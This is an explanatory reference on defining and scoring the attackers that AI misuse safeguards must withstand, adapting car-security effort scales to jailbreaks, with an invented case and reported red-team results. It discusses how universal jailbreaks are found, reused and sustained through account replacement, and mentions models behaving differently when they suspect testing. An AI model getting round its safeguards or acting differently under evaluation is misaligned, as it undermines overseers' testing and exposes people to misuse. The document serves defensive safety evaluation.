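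| Version 2.2, jailbreaker | – | – | – | "Realistic" access | "Realistic" resources |
| Version 2.2, weight thief | – | Implied by type of group | – | Defined for insiders | State-level resources mostly excluded |
| Version 3.4, known weapons | – | Basic technical background | – | Product or stolen weights | – |
| Version 3.4, new weapons | – | Recent PhDs from top programmes | – | Product or stolen weights | Millions of dollars |
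| Version 3.4, weight thief at RAND level 4 | 1 year | About 100 experienced people | – | State support | Up to $10 million |
| OpenAI, "High" for weapons | – | Basic relevant background | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, "Critical" for hacking | – | Little needed | – | "Right" access | "Right" tools |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | – | – | – | – | Low to medium |
| UK principles | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
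| EU Security Goal | Signatory decides | Signatory decides | Signatory decides | Must consider insiders | Signatory decides |

Developers state expertise more often than any other factor, usually as a level of education. This makes sense for weapons, where a shortage of skilled people has been a major obstacle. Education level is much less informative about jailbreaks, because people don't learn how to fool a classifier by studying biology.

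None of the developers' statements specifies what the attacker knows about the target. An outsider who has to guess how a classifier works has a harder job than a former employee who helped build it, and the car scale gives up to 11 points for that difference in knowledge. Opportunity is easier to infer, because anyone can open an account with a public service. But a company that bans accounts should still state whether it assumes the attacker can get new ones.

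The most damaging gap is that no statement specifies how long a jailbreaker keeps trying. The two times in the table are for someone making a weapon and someone stealing weights. At the invented block rate from the start of this reference, an attacker who makes ten attempts almost always fails and one who makes 5,000 almost always succeeds, yet a description that leaves out persistence can fit both.

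### Is it better to stay vague?

Developers have reasonable grounds for leaving these cells blank. A precise clause could help an attacker. If a company announces that it tests against 200 hours of effort, a patient group learns that a longer attack may be worth trying. Someone who reads that testers never had inside knowledge might try to bribe a former employee.

A precise description of an attacker is also easier to get wrong than a vague one, and a figure such as "200 hours" might give readers more confidence than the evidence deserves. Anthropic's first policy told testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this and other specifics with a general duty to match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries", arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science was not mature enough for confident predictions.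 Car engineers have had similar trouble, because analysts using the same scale can disagree about how many points to assign.

Still, a claim that safeguards withstand "realistic" attackers cannot be proved false if the developer doesn't define "realistic". If someone breaks the safeguards, the developer can always reply that the attacker was not realistic, so the claim gives users no information.

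Developers also have less security reason to be vague about which attackers a claim covers than about how their safeguards work. Publishing how a classifier works may well help someone defeat it, whereas publishing how much effort it withstands reveals where testing stopped but not where the weakness is. Street barrier ratings carry the same risk, since an attacker can read the tested mass and speed and look for a heavier truck. Buyers still need those figures to judge whether a barrier suits the street.

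If a detail is dangerous, a developer can withhold it from the public and show it to a reviewer. Anthropic already has rules for this in its Risk Reports. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it counts a report as "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. That would be a good test for a scope clause too. However, Anthropic's policy currently requires outside review of a significantly redacted report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. A heavily redacted clause about jailbreakers could therefore go without outside review if it covers a less capable model.

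Developers can avoid false precision more simply, by using wide bands. The car scale has only five bands for time, and a developer that has done any red-teaming should be able to pick one.

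## Writing and scoring the scope clause

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company called Tarn runs a general assistant on its servers, and people use it through accounts. Tests show that without safeguards the assistant could guide someone with little training through making a poisonous gas. The work takes at least three weeks because each failed batch raises new questions. Tarn trains the assistant to refuse, runs classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and bans accounts that repeatedly trigger them. It keeps the model's weights private.

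The set-up resembles one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The adversary in that paper is a novice who has little or no experience in the harmful field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. That description fits the person who wants the gas but doesn't cover the jailbreaker, so Tarn's clause needs a second one.

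Tarn takes the first line of its scope clause from its usage policy. The method in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts by turning a rule for users ("users are not allowed to...") into a requirement on the developer ("safeguards must prevent users from..."). Tarn's safeguards must prevent users from getting help to make poisonous gas. The rest of the clause has to specify which users it covers and how hard they try.

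### The five factors for a language model

The points below come from the car standard's example table. The descriptions beside them are a proposal that nobody has tested.

| Factor | Levels (points) |
|---|---|
| Time spent getting past the safeguards | Up to 8 hours (0), 40 hours (1), 160 hours (4), 1,000 hours (17), more (19) |
| Skill in evading safeguards | Pastes what others wrote (0), adjusts known jailbreaks (3), invents new ones (6), several inventors with different skills (8) |
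| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public (0), shared with partners under contract (3), confined to one team (7), confined to a few named staff (11) |
| Account access | No risk of a ban (0), a ban is unlikely before the work is done (1), loses accounts and has to replace them (4), needs a vetted identity or institution (10) |
| Computing and money | Under $1,000 (0), up to $50,000 (4), up to $1 million (7), more (9) |

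The car scale counts calendar time, so it would rate five people working for one week as less effort than one person working for five weeks. Counting hours of work avoids this, but it doesn't capture scripts, which can send thousands of requests with no further work from the attacker, so the clause also has to limit the number of accounts or attempts.

An attacker's skill with AI needs a separate rating from their knowledge of the harmful field, as in Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang gives the examples of a radicalised microbiologist who works alone in a university laboratory and has barely used AI, and a group of five criminals who are fluent with AI but know little about their target. With a single rating, an assessor could call both "moderately capable", even though they want different things from a model.

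Only skill in evading the safeguards should earn points. Suppose Tarn gave 6 more points because making the gas also takes an expert chemist. An attack that scored 14 would then score 20, and its feasibility would fall from medium to low, even though the safeguards were no stronger. The clause should state skill in chemistry as a separate limit.

The line between proficient and expert attackers also needs care. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a proficient attacker as familiar with the system's security behaviour, which would fit almost anyone whom a chatbot has refused a few times. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a sharper test. An expert can create new techniques or redesign complex ones, while a proficient attacker only adjusts settings as a manual describes.

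Developers will be tempted to give themselves points for secrecy. Breier and Hou rate the attacker's knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attack needs controlled information, and a recent simulation supports this rule. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated an attacker who had no design data for a car's lane-keeping system. The attacker recorded ordinary traffic on the car's network, fitted a statistical model to it, and then sent false position readings that drifted too slowly to look odd. The car moved 1.25 metres sideways, and 0.9 metres was enough to take it out of its lane. An attacker with full design data did about as well, but the attack that didn't need the data scored 13 points fewer, which raised its feasibility rating from low to high. People who probe a language model can learn from its refusals in much the same way.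 To claim 7 points because only one team knows its classifier's rules, Tarn has to show that an outsider can't work out enough of them by querying the model.

A developer can easily count a ban twice. In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, testers keep working after the point where they would have lost an account, and the developer adds time to their total to account for the ban. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. This is a sensible way to measure a ban, but a developer who uses it should not also award points for account access.

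### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

Tarn's engineers judge that an expert with public information and an ordinary computer could find a universal jailbreak in just under a month, and would lose several accounts doing so. Once the expert posts the prompt online, anybody with an account can paste it in.

| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Reusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month (4) | Minutes (0) |
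| Skill in evasion | Expert (6) | None (0) |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Account access | Limited by bans (4) | One ordinary account (1) |
| Computing and money | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 14 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |
| Risk value if the harm is severe | 4 | 5 |

The gap in difficulty between finding an attack and copying it is wider for jailbreaks than it usually is for hardware attacks. Breier and Hou score an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at 14 for the first person to manage it and 8 for a follower who has a spare part in a laboratory. That follower still needs special equipment, some skill and up to a week, while someone who copies a jailbreak needs none of these.

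Smart card evaluators score the two jobs separately, then add the scores. The ENISA guidance gives more points for time spent repeating an attack than for time spent devising it. A job of up to a day earns 3 points in the repeat and 1 in the original. This is reasonable if every stolen card takes fresh work. For Tarn, the sum would be 15, which is still medium, but the rating would no longer reflect the person who only pastes. ENISA makes an exception that fits Tarn better, because a universal jailbreak is a lot like a master key. If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, the repeat generally earns no points.

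The claim "No one can find a universal jailbreak in under 160 hours" could be true even when a layman pastes in a jailbreak that took someone else longer to find. A scope clause therefore has to state whether it covers people who copy attacks as well as people who find them.

No safeguard can make pasting laborious, so for copiers Tarn has to limit how long a jailbreak keeps working. ENISA gives the example of a thief who needs a week to extract the keys from a stolen card. The attack is not practical if the card holds only its own keys and the operator cancels lost cards within days, but if the card holds keys for the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile. Tarn's gas takes at least three weeks of questions, so a jailbreak that stops working after three days is of limited use to a beginner.

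Clymer and colleagues make a similar argument, with one month for the developer to respond. In their simulation, which used example parameters, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. But they assume that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. A real attacker might save up 300 questions and ask them all in one afternoon, or move from one short-lived jailbreak to the next. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to deal with harms that unfold faster than a developer can respond, and Tarn could not use this argument for such harms.

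### How one judgement moves the rating

A total of 14 is the lowest that counts as medium feasibility, so a small disagreement can change the rating. If a rater decides that the finder only adjusted a known jailbreak, the skill score falls from 6 points to 3, the total drops to 11, and feasibility becomes high. Which skill score is right depends on the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined known techniques at random and found universal jailbreaks for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

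The 4 points for bans are just as uncertain, because Tarn can only ban people it notices. In ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping simulation, seven monitors raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time during the stealthy attack, compared with 66% to 100% during conventional attacks. The usual calculation still gave the stealthy attack and four conventional attacks the same risk value, so ud din and Ahmed propose including measured detection in the rating. If Tarn's classifiers miss the jailbreak while the expert is developing it, the expert keeps the account, access scores 1, and the total is again 11.

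A mistake about time pushes the rating the other way. If the attack takes 170 hours instead of 160, it crosses the steep step in the car scale and the total rises to 27, or very low feasibility. On the time scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs print, the total would be 20, or low. A ten-hour difference and the choice of table can therefore produce three different ratings. Tarn should publish each judgement next to its points. Where a plausible change to a judgement would make the rating worse, it should claim the worse rating until it has evidence for the better one.

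### Choosing the cut-off from the harm

Tarn measured 14, so it could promise to withstand every attack that scores 13 or less. The promise would be true for finding a jailbreak but worthless as a safety claim, because Tarn would be promising only what its safeguards already did. If the safeguards got weaker, Tarn could lower the promise to match.

The cut-off should come from the harm. Tarn can get one by reading the example risk matrix in *Risk Assessment Graphs* backwards. It adopts the carmakers' common rule of reducing every risk with a value of 3 or more, and looks up how hard the easiest attack has to be for each level of harm:

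| Worst harm | Lowest acceptable score for the easiest attack |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No minimum |
| Moderate | 14 |
| Major | 20 |
| Severe | 25 |

A gas that could kill people is a severe harm, so the minimum score is 25. Tarn's assistant fails with scores of 14 and 1.

Even a cutoff of 25 is too lenient here. The impact scale stops at "severe", so a crash that could kill one person gets the same rating as a gas that could kill dozens. An expert who spends six weeks on a jailbreak scores 27 and would fall outside the promise, though six weeks is not long to plan an attack. Zhang cites figures on terrorism cases in the United States from 1980 to 2016, where about half of the 272 cases with usable dates involved more than 95 days of planning. Money was usually more limited. Of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, although the September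 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

These figures are generous limits because they cover whole plots, and no plotter would spend all of that time on jailbreaks. Tarn decides to cover an expert with 1,000 hours and $50,000, as well as every attack that scores less than 25. Its assistant does not meet this requirement. Tarn can strengthen the safeguards, remove the dangerous chemistry from the model or hold back the release. To lower the cut-off, it would have to argue that the gas is less dangerous than it thought.

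### The clause

Suppose Tarn rebuilds its classifiers and sets up a team to repair them quickly. It then drafts the following clause, to sign only if testing supports it:

1. Uses covered. This claim covers all use of Assistant 3 through accounts that Tarn hosts, in any language, including files that users upload and web pages that the assistant reads. The harm is help with making or releasing a gas that could kill people.
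2. People who simply ask. Whatever their motive, no more than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests for such help gets a useful answer.
3. People who look for a jailbreak. No person or group will find a universal jailbreak with 1,000 hours of work in total, $50,000, expert skill in evasion, public knowledge of our safeguards and 20 accounts. We also cover any other way of finding one that scores less than 25 on the attached table, including by former staff. "Universal" means that it gets useful answers to at least half of our test questions.
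4. People who copy a jailbreak. No universal jailbreak will work for more than three days after anyone except its finder first uses it, whether they found it online, bought it or got it from a friend.
5. Skill in chemistry. Items 2 to 4 apply to everyone up to and including people with a chemistry degree and some laboratory experience.
6. Not covered: professional weapons chemists. In our November 2026 tests, the assistant gave experienced chemists no measurable help, even without safeguards.
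7. Not covered: anyone who needs more than the limits in item 3 to find a jailbreak. The risk value is 2. We retain this risk because such an attack takes rare skill and over six months' full-time work, or comparable resources. If the finder shares the jailbreak, item 4 applies.
8. Covered by other documents: theft of the model's weights (our security claim), and wrong or distressing answers (our product safety file).
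9. Expiry. This claim expires on 31 July 2027.
10. Earlier end. The claim is void if a universal jailbreak outlasts the limit in item 4, if someone finds one within the limits in item 3, if we change the model, the classifiers or the rules for bans, if somebody publishes an attack on a similar classifier, or if new tests show that the assistant helps professional chemists.

Item 4 will be the hardest to satisfy, because Tarn has to notice a jailbreak that two friends share in private. Tarn cannot promise repairs only for published jailbreaks, although that would be much easier, because a privately shared one takes no more effort to use. It therefore also scores 1 and has a risk value of 5, which is too high for Tarn to retain under its own rule.

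Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that produces the same response as unrestricted access would. Under this definition, Tarn could ignore a jailbreak that got good answers to nine questions in ten.

Items 6 and 7 exclude people for different reasons. In item 6, Tarn excludes weapons chemists because they gain nothing from the assistant, which makes the harm from it negligible. Effort can't justify excluding them, since they could paste in a jailbreak as easily as anyone. The claim that they gain nothing depends entirely on the November tests, so item 10 reopens the question if later tests give a different result. The exclusion in item 7 does depend on effort, so a method that takes less effort would undo it.

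A developer may also want to argue that an attacker has an easier route elsewhere. Breier and Hou accept this argument for cars only if the easier route requires no more of any of the five factors and leads to all of the same damage. Suppose a chemistry textbook contained the recipe for Tarn's gas. Tarn could perhaps stop worrying about users who ask for the recipe, but not about those who ask why their last batch failed, because they couldn't find that out from the book.

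Here is how the same company might have written the clause on a worse day:

> Our assistant does not give malicious actors meaningful help with chemical weapons. We have tested it extensively against realistic, moderately resourced threat actors. Deliberate violations of our usage policy and attacks by highly sophisticated actors are out of scope. We review our safeguards regularly.

| Wording | Fault |
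|---|---|
| "malicious actors" | Omits the curious student who finds a jailbreak and posts it |
| "meaningful help" | Sets no measure, so one useful answer may or may not count |
| "tested extensively" | Gives no hours, attempts or accounts |
| "realistic, moderately resourced" | Gives a tester no budget and no level of skill to imitate |
| "Deliberate violations of our usage policy" | Excludes nearly everyone who would want the gas |
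| "highly sophisticated actors" | Gives no reason for the exclusion and ignores people who copy those actors' jailbreaks |
| "regularly" | Sets no expiry date and no event that ends the claim |

Most of this wording sounds responsible, and a reader in a hurry might prefer it to Tarn's ten items, which admit to more.

### What a reviewer should check

Excluding people by intent alone is probably the easiest mistake to catch. The reviewer takes ten logged conversations and asks the developer to sort them into covered and not covered. If the developer has to guess what the user was planning, the clause is unusable, because a log shows what people typed but rarely why they typed it. Tarn's clause passes because its items depend on what people do and what resources they have.

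To check whether a clause names an actor without stating the actor's resources, the reviewer can try to write a job advertisement and a budget for someone to play the attacker. Any figure the reviewer has to make up is missing from the clause. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found many that would fail this test because they use phrases such as "low-skilled actor" and "terrorists". A 2024 policy from the AI company Magic came much closer to passing. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. A reviewer could hire that person, although the policy describes someone using a model to attack infrastructure, not someone trying to jailbreak the model.

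Omitted groups take more work to find. The reviewer can start with the list of eight kinds of people, from the parent who trusts a wrong dose to the thief who copies the weights, and look for each one in the clause. The reviewer can then invent people who fall just outside the limits and score them. Suppose Tarn had left out the second sentence of item 3. A former employee who knows the classifier's rules (7), has some skill in evasion (3), needs a week (1) and has to replace banned accounts (4) would then be outside the clause, because the item assumes public knowledge. That attack scores 15, for a risk value of 4, and Tarn would have accepted it without giving a reason in the clause. The limits can also be unclear about people working together. If item 3 allowed 1,000 hours "per person", nobody could tell whether it covered five people with 5,000 hours between them.

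Zhang asks whether counting success within 5 tries or within 100 better reflects the attacker's time and money. A reviewer should ask how many attempts an account gets before a ban and how many accounts the attacker can open. With the invented safeguard that stops 999 of every 1,000 independent attempts and a ban after 50 attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of success, but an attacker with the 20 accounts in item 3 has about a 63% chance.

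## Testing the claim against the stated adversary and reopening it

A reviewer can find most of the faults in Tarn's clause by reading it, but only testing can show whether the clause is true. Item 2, on people who simply ask, is fairly easy to test. If Tarn sends the assistant 30,000 varied requests and gets no useful answer, Tarn can be about 95% confident that the true rate of useful answers is below 1 in 10,000, as long as the requests resemble the ones real users send.

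Item 3, on people who look for a jailbreak, is much harder to test. A universal jailbreak found within the limits refutes it, but one group's failure to find one is only weak evidence for it, because if one in five groups with those resources would succeed, a single test team still has an 80% chance of failing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one group in ten would succeed, Tarn would need 29 teams to try and all fail, which at 1,000 hours each is about 16 years of full-time work. Hiring testers who are better than the attacker in the clause is cheaper, because each failure is then stronger evidence.

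### From red team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues build their example safety case on that idea. In the example, a developer wants to show that an assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. The adversary is the novice with a small budget described earlier.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Testers have an advantage over real attackers because they may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs the answers in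 a workable order. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extrapolates them.

An "uplift model" turns the curves into risk. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. Experts estimate this curve for a world without the assistant and again for an assistant with no safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards they take longer by E(r), the time the red team needed to get r requests answered. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

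p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The risk then depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going. With *a* attempts a year, damage D from each success, and f(t) for the distribution of attempt lengths:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, and what remains is the risk the assistant adds. (Clymer and colleagues print the unguarded curve in the formula for the world without an assistant. This looks like a slip, because it would make any safeguarded assistant seem to reduce risk.)

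In an example with invented numbers, each day of useful work requires two more days of evasion, so a 180-day attempt against the safeguards achieves what 60 days would achieve without them.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 9 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 1 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.019 | 0.65 | 0.095 |

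The assistant adds 0.631 successes a year without safeguards and 0.076 with them, or about one every 13 years. The developer multiplies the rate with safeguards by the damage and compares the result with the threshold.

Experts estimate the number of attempts, their length and the damage by judgement. Car security engineers avoid estimating quantities like these and rate effort instead. If the experts guess a tenth of the true number of attempts, the estimated risk is also a tenth of the true figure. The share of the added risk that the safeguards remove is less sensitive to these guesses. In the example, it is 88% whatever the number of attempts or the damage, and it falls only to 82% if half of the attempts last 180 days. A developer who distrusts the absolute risk estimate could still report the share.

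Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Attempts shorter than two weeks never succeed.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
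- Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second and third look the most fragile, because a capable assistant may lead to misuse by people who would never have attempted it otherwise, and one published jailbreak helps every attacker at once.

The developer also follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, with a red team that can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

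Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary but defend it with the simulation described earlier, in which the risk took three months to build up. That simulation assumes that a universal jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model. A jailbreak in the news would probably attract more people, so the real margin may be shorter. A month would also be too long for Tarn, who needs about three weeks of questions for the gas.

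### Are the testers as able as the attackers?

The whole estimate depends on the claim that red teamers are "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors". As evidence, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, give them no shares in the company, and provide at least the information and tools a novice would have. These hiring rules are sensible, but they don't measure how well novices perform. A developer could measure this directly by giving a few dozen novices the same harmless substitute questions and comparing their curves with the red team's.

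The comparison would probably come out as Clymer and colleagues expect, but it is a comparison "on average", and a safeguard can fail when a single attacker gets lucky. Suppose each of ten testers has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each of 10,000 curious users has a 0.1% chance. Each tester is 50 times as likely to succeed as each user, yet the ten testers together have only a 40% chance of finding one, while the users are almost certain to. Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people can look for jailbreaks after release, which is why their red team keeps working after release. A test before release is therefore poor evidence about the crowd, even though it is decent evidence about one attacker.

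Tarn's test team needs chemists as well as jailbreakers, because a chemistry graduate can tell when an answer is wrong and ask a better question. It also needs access to other AI models, since an attacker could spend part of the $50,000 on them.

An attacker's motivation is harder to copy. Clymer and colleagues would drop contractors who do much worse than their peers, to keep the rest from getting bored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a private bounty on the model's hacking safeguards that received 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep the participants engaged. An attacker with a grievance may not need such incentives. Testers also have to obey the law, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to account for illegal ways an attacker could replace banned accounts.

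The model, as well as the testers, may make test results unreliable. The safety case assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported "significant" rates of evaluation awareness in the model behind Fable 5. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, refusal training will look stronger than it is. This should affect test results for a separate classifier less.

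### What testers measured in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known attack. Breaking the later model took over 7 hours and required a new attack, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

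That is a fortyfold improvement, but the scale proposed for Tarn barely reflects it. Both times fall in or near the lowest band, which covers up to 8 hours and adds no points. The total rises from about 3 to 6 only because the second attack required an inventor, and both totals still count as high feasibility. Developers should publish the hours along with the points, or readers will miss real progress.

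Results also transfer badly from one topic to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Davies gave the example of a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Across developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, target a single category of request. Tarn therefore can't support a clause about poisonous gas with a test on viruses or hacking. It also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break, because AISI found almost no correlation between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097).

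Developers' own programmes have produced much larger numbers. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, though testers found narrower ones. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. By 5 June, a public bounty on safeguards like those of Fable 5 had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Those attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on single, simpler tasks.

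A thousand hours is also the limit in Tarn's item 3, but the bounty would be a weak test of it. A thousand people who try for an hour each mostly repeat the same early mistakes, whereas one team can build on what it learned the week before. The participants had no programming access, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They also attacked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Anthropic discloses all these limitations.

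Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a result closer to what Tarn needs. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested the model's hacking safeguards for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreak? | Points for time | Points for skill |
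|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier model, biology | 10 minutes | Yes | 0 | 3 at most |
| AISI, later model, biology | Over 7 hours | Yes | 0 or 1 | 6 |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, as CNAS reports | Within 6 hours | Yes | 0 | Probably 6 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, as CNAS reports | 1,700 hours, pooled | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, public bounty, hacking | About 1,000 hours, pooled | No | Unclear | Mixed |
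| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1, hacking, as Anthropic reports | 74 hours | No | At least 4 | Probably 6 |

A failed test sets a minimum score for the attack. If experts fail for 74 hours, success would take them longer than that, so the attack belongs at least in the 160-hour band, which is worth 4 points. Adding 6 points for skill gives a minimum of 10, and 4 more for bans would make it 14, or medium feasibility. This is a good result for the safeguards but still far below the 25 that Tarn set for a lethal gas. Because the score rises steeply after 160 hours, Tarn could get past 25 by stopping the test at 161 hours. But the promise in item 3 is 1,000 hours, so the test has to last that long.

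### What would refute the claim

Anthropic expected Fable 5's hacking safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a rough scope clause because it states a time and a level of skill, and AISI tested it almost immediately. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The safeguards therefore lasted a few hours if answers to single questions count as a failure, but were still holding when AISI reported if only complete attacks count. Anthropic had not said which it meant. AISI added that its times did not measure relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

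A similar public argument had begun within days of the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Tarn's clause could settle such a dispute because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets useful answers to at least half of the test questions. A referee could run the hacker's prompt on the questions and count the useful answers. For this to work, someone other than Tarn should hold the questions and grade the answers.

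The list of forbidden help also has to stay fixed. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic rejected one because it was a case of finding and fixing a software flaw, which its policy for the model permits. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 also gave only permitted kinds of help. In four of those, the testers eventually got a working attack, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much without Fable 5.1, which may well be right. But Fable 5.1 allows some searches for flaws that Fable 5 was meant to block, and a developer that permits more will record fewer jailbreaks even if attackers get just as much help. Tarn avoids this problem by defining the harm as help with making the gas, regardless of what its usage policy permits at the time.

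### A clause that reopens

Both car standards still apply after a car is sold. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to continually gather security information from chosen sources, decide in advance what will trigger a closer look, and evaluate and manage the weaknesses they find. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires them to watch for hazards that their analysis missed once the car is in operation. A model developer needs both kinds of monitoring, because jailbreaks tend to turn up on forums and in bounty reports, while new kinds of careless or distressed users show up in ordinary conversations.

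AISI lists several developments that may force a developer to revise a safety case in AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the work with Clymer: new routes to harm, clever jailbreaks, and steps outside the AI system that get easier. For Tarn, the events might look like this:

| Event | What it could undermine | Tarn's response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes or sells a jailbreak for the assistant | Items 3 and 4 | Run it on the test questions that day and start repairs |
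| Researchers release a new attack tool | The hours and skill behind item 3 | Give the tool to the test team and repeat the test |
| Tarn releases a more capable model | Every item, including the exclusion of weapons chemists | Repeat all tests before release |
| Tarn changes its classifiers or ban rules | Items 2 to 4 | Repeat the tests that relied on them |
| Somebody leaks how the classifiers work | Item 3, because "public knowledge" now includes the leak | Retest with the leaked material |
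| A new product makes the chemistry easier | Item 5, and the three weeks behind item 4 | Ask chemists to estimate the time again |
| Logs reveal a group of users nobody had listed | The whole scope | Sort and score the group |

A new tool can quickly make the attacker described in a safety claim out of date. On 17 February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's result of 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak was then a few weeks old. It was still accurate, but it covered only attackers without this tool, because the testers hadn't had it. Before Fable 5's release, Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply the technique to safeguards like the model's. It got some single answers but found no universal jailbreak, so Anthropic could then make a claim about attackers who have the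 tool.

Reopening a safety claim can also disrupt legitimate use, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way round its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests, and restored access on 1 July.

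The 19 days fit within the one-month period that Clymer and colleagues assume, but only because the model was offline throughout. If Tarn had needed 19 days to retrain a classifier, it would have had to switch the assistant off to keep its three-day promise.

It is less clear that the event deserved this response. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every model it tried could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. While the model was still offline, CNAS reported that the government had called the source of the jailbreak report a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the jailbreak's severity was still contested. There was no agreed scale for rating that severity.

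Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with industry partners, for hacking jailbreaks only. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can get it. Skill in hacking counts under the first score and skill with language models under the third. Tarn makes the same separation for chemistry. Reviewers may raise the total but not lower it, which is a good rule for any score a developer gives itself.

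Tarn could use such a scale to fix its item 10, which voids the claim whenever someone publishes an attack on a similar classifier. Researchers publish such attacks so often that the claim would seldom be in force. A better version would suspend the claim after a severe jailbreak and require only a retest after a minor one.

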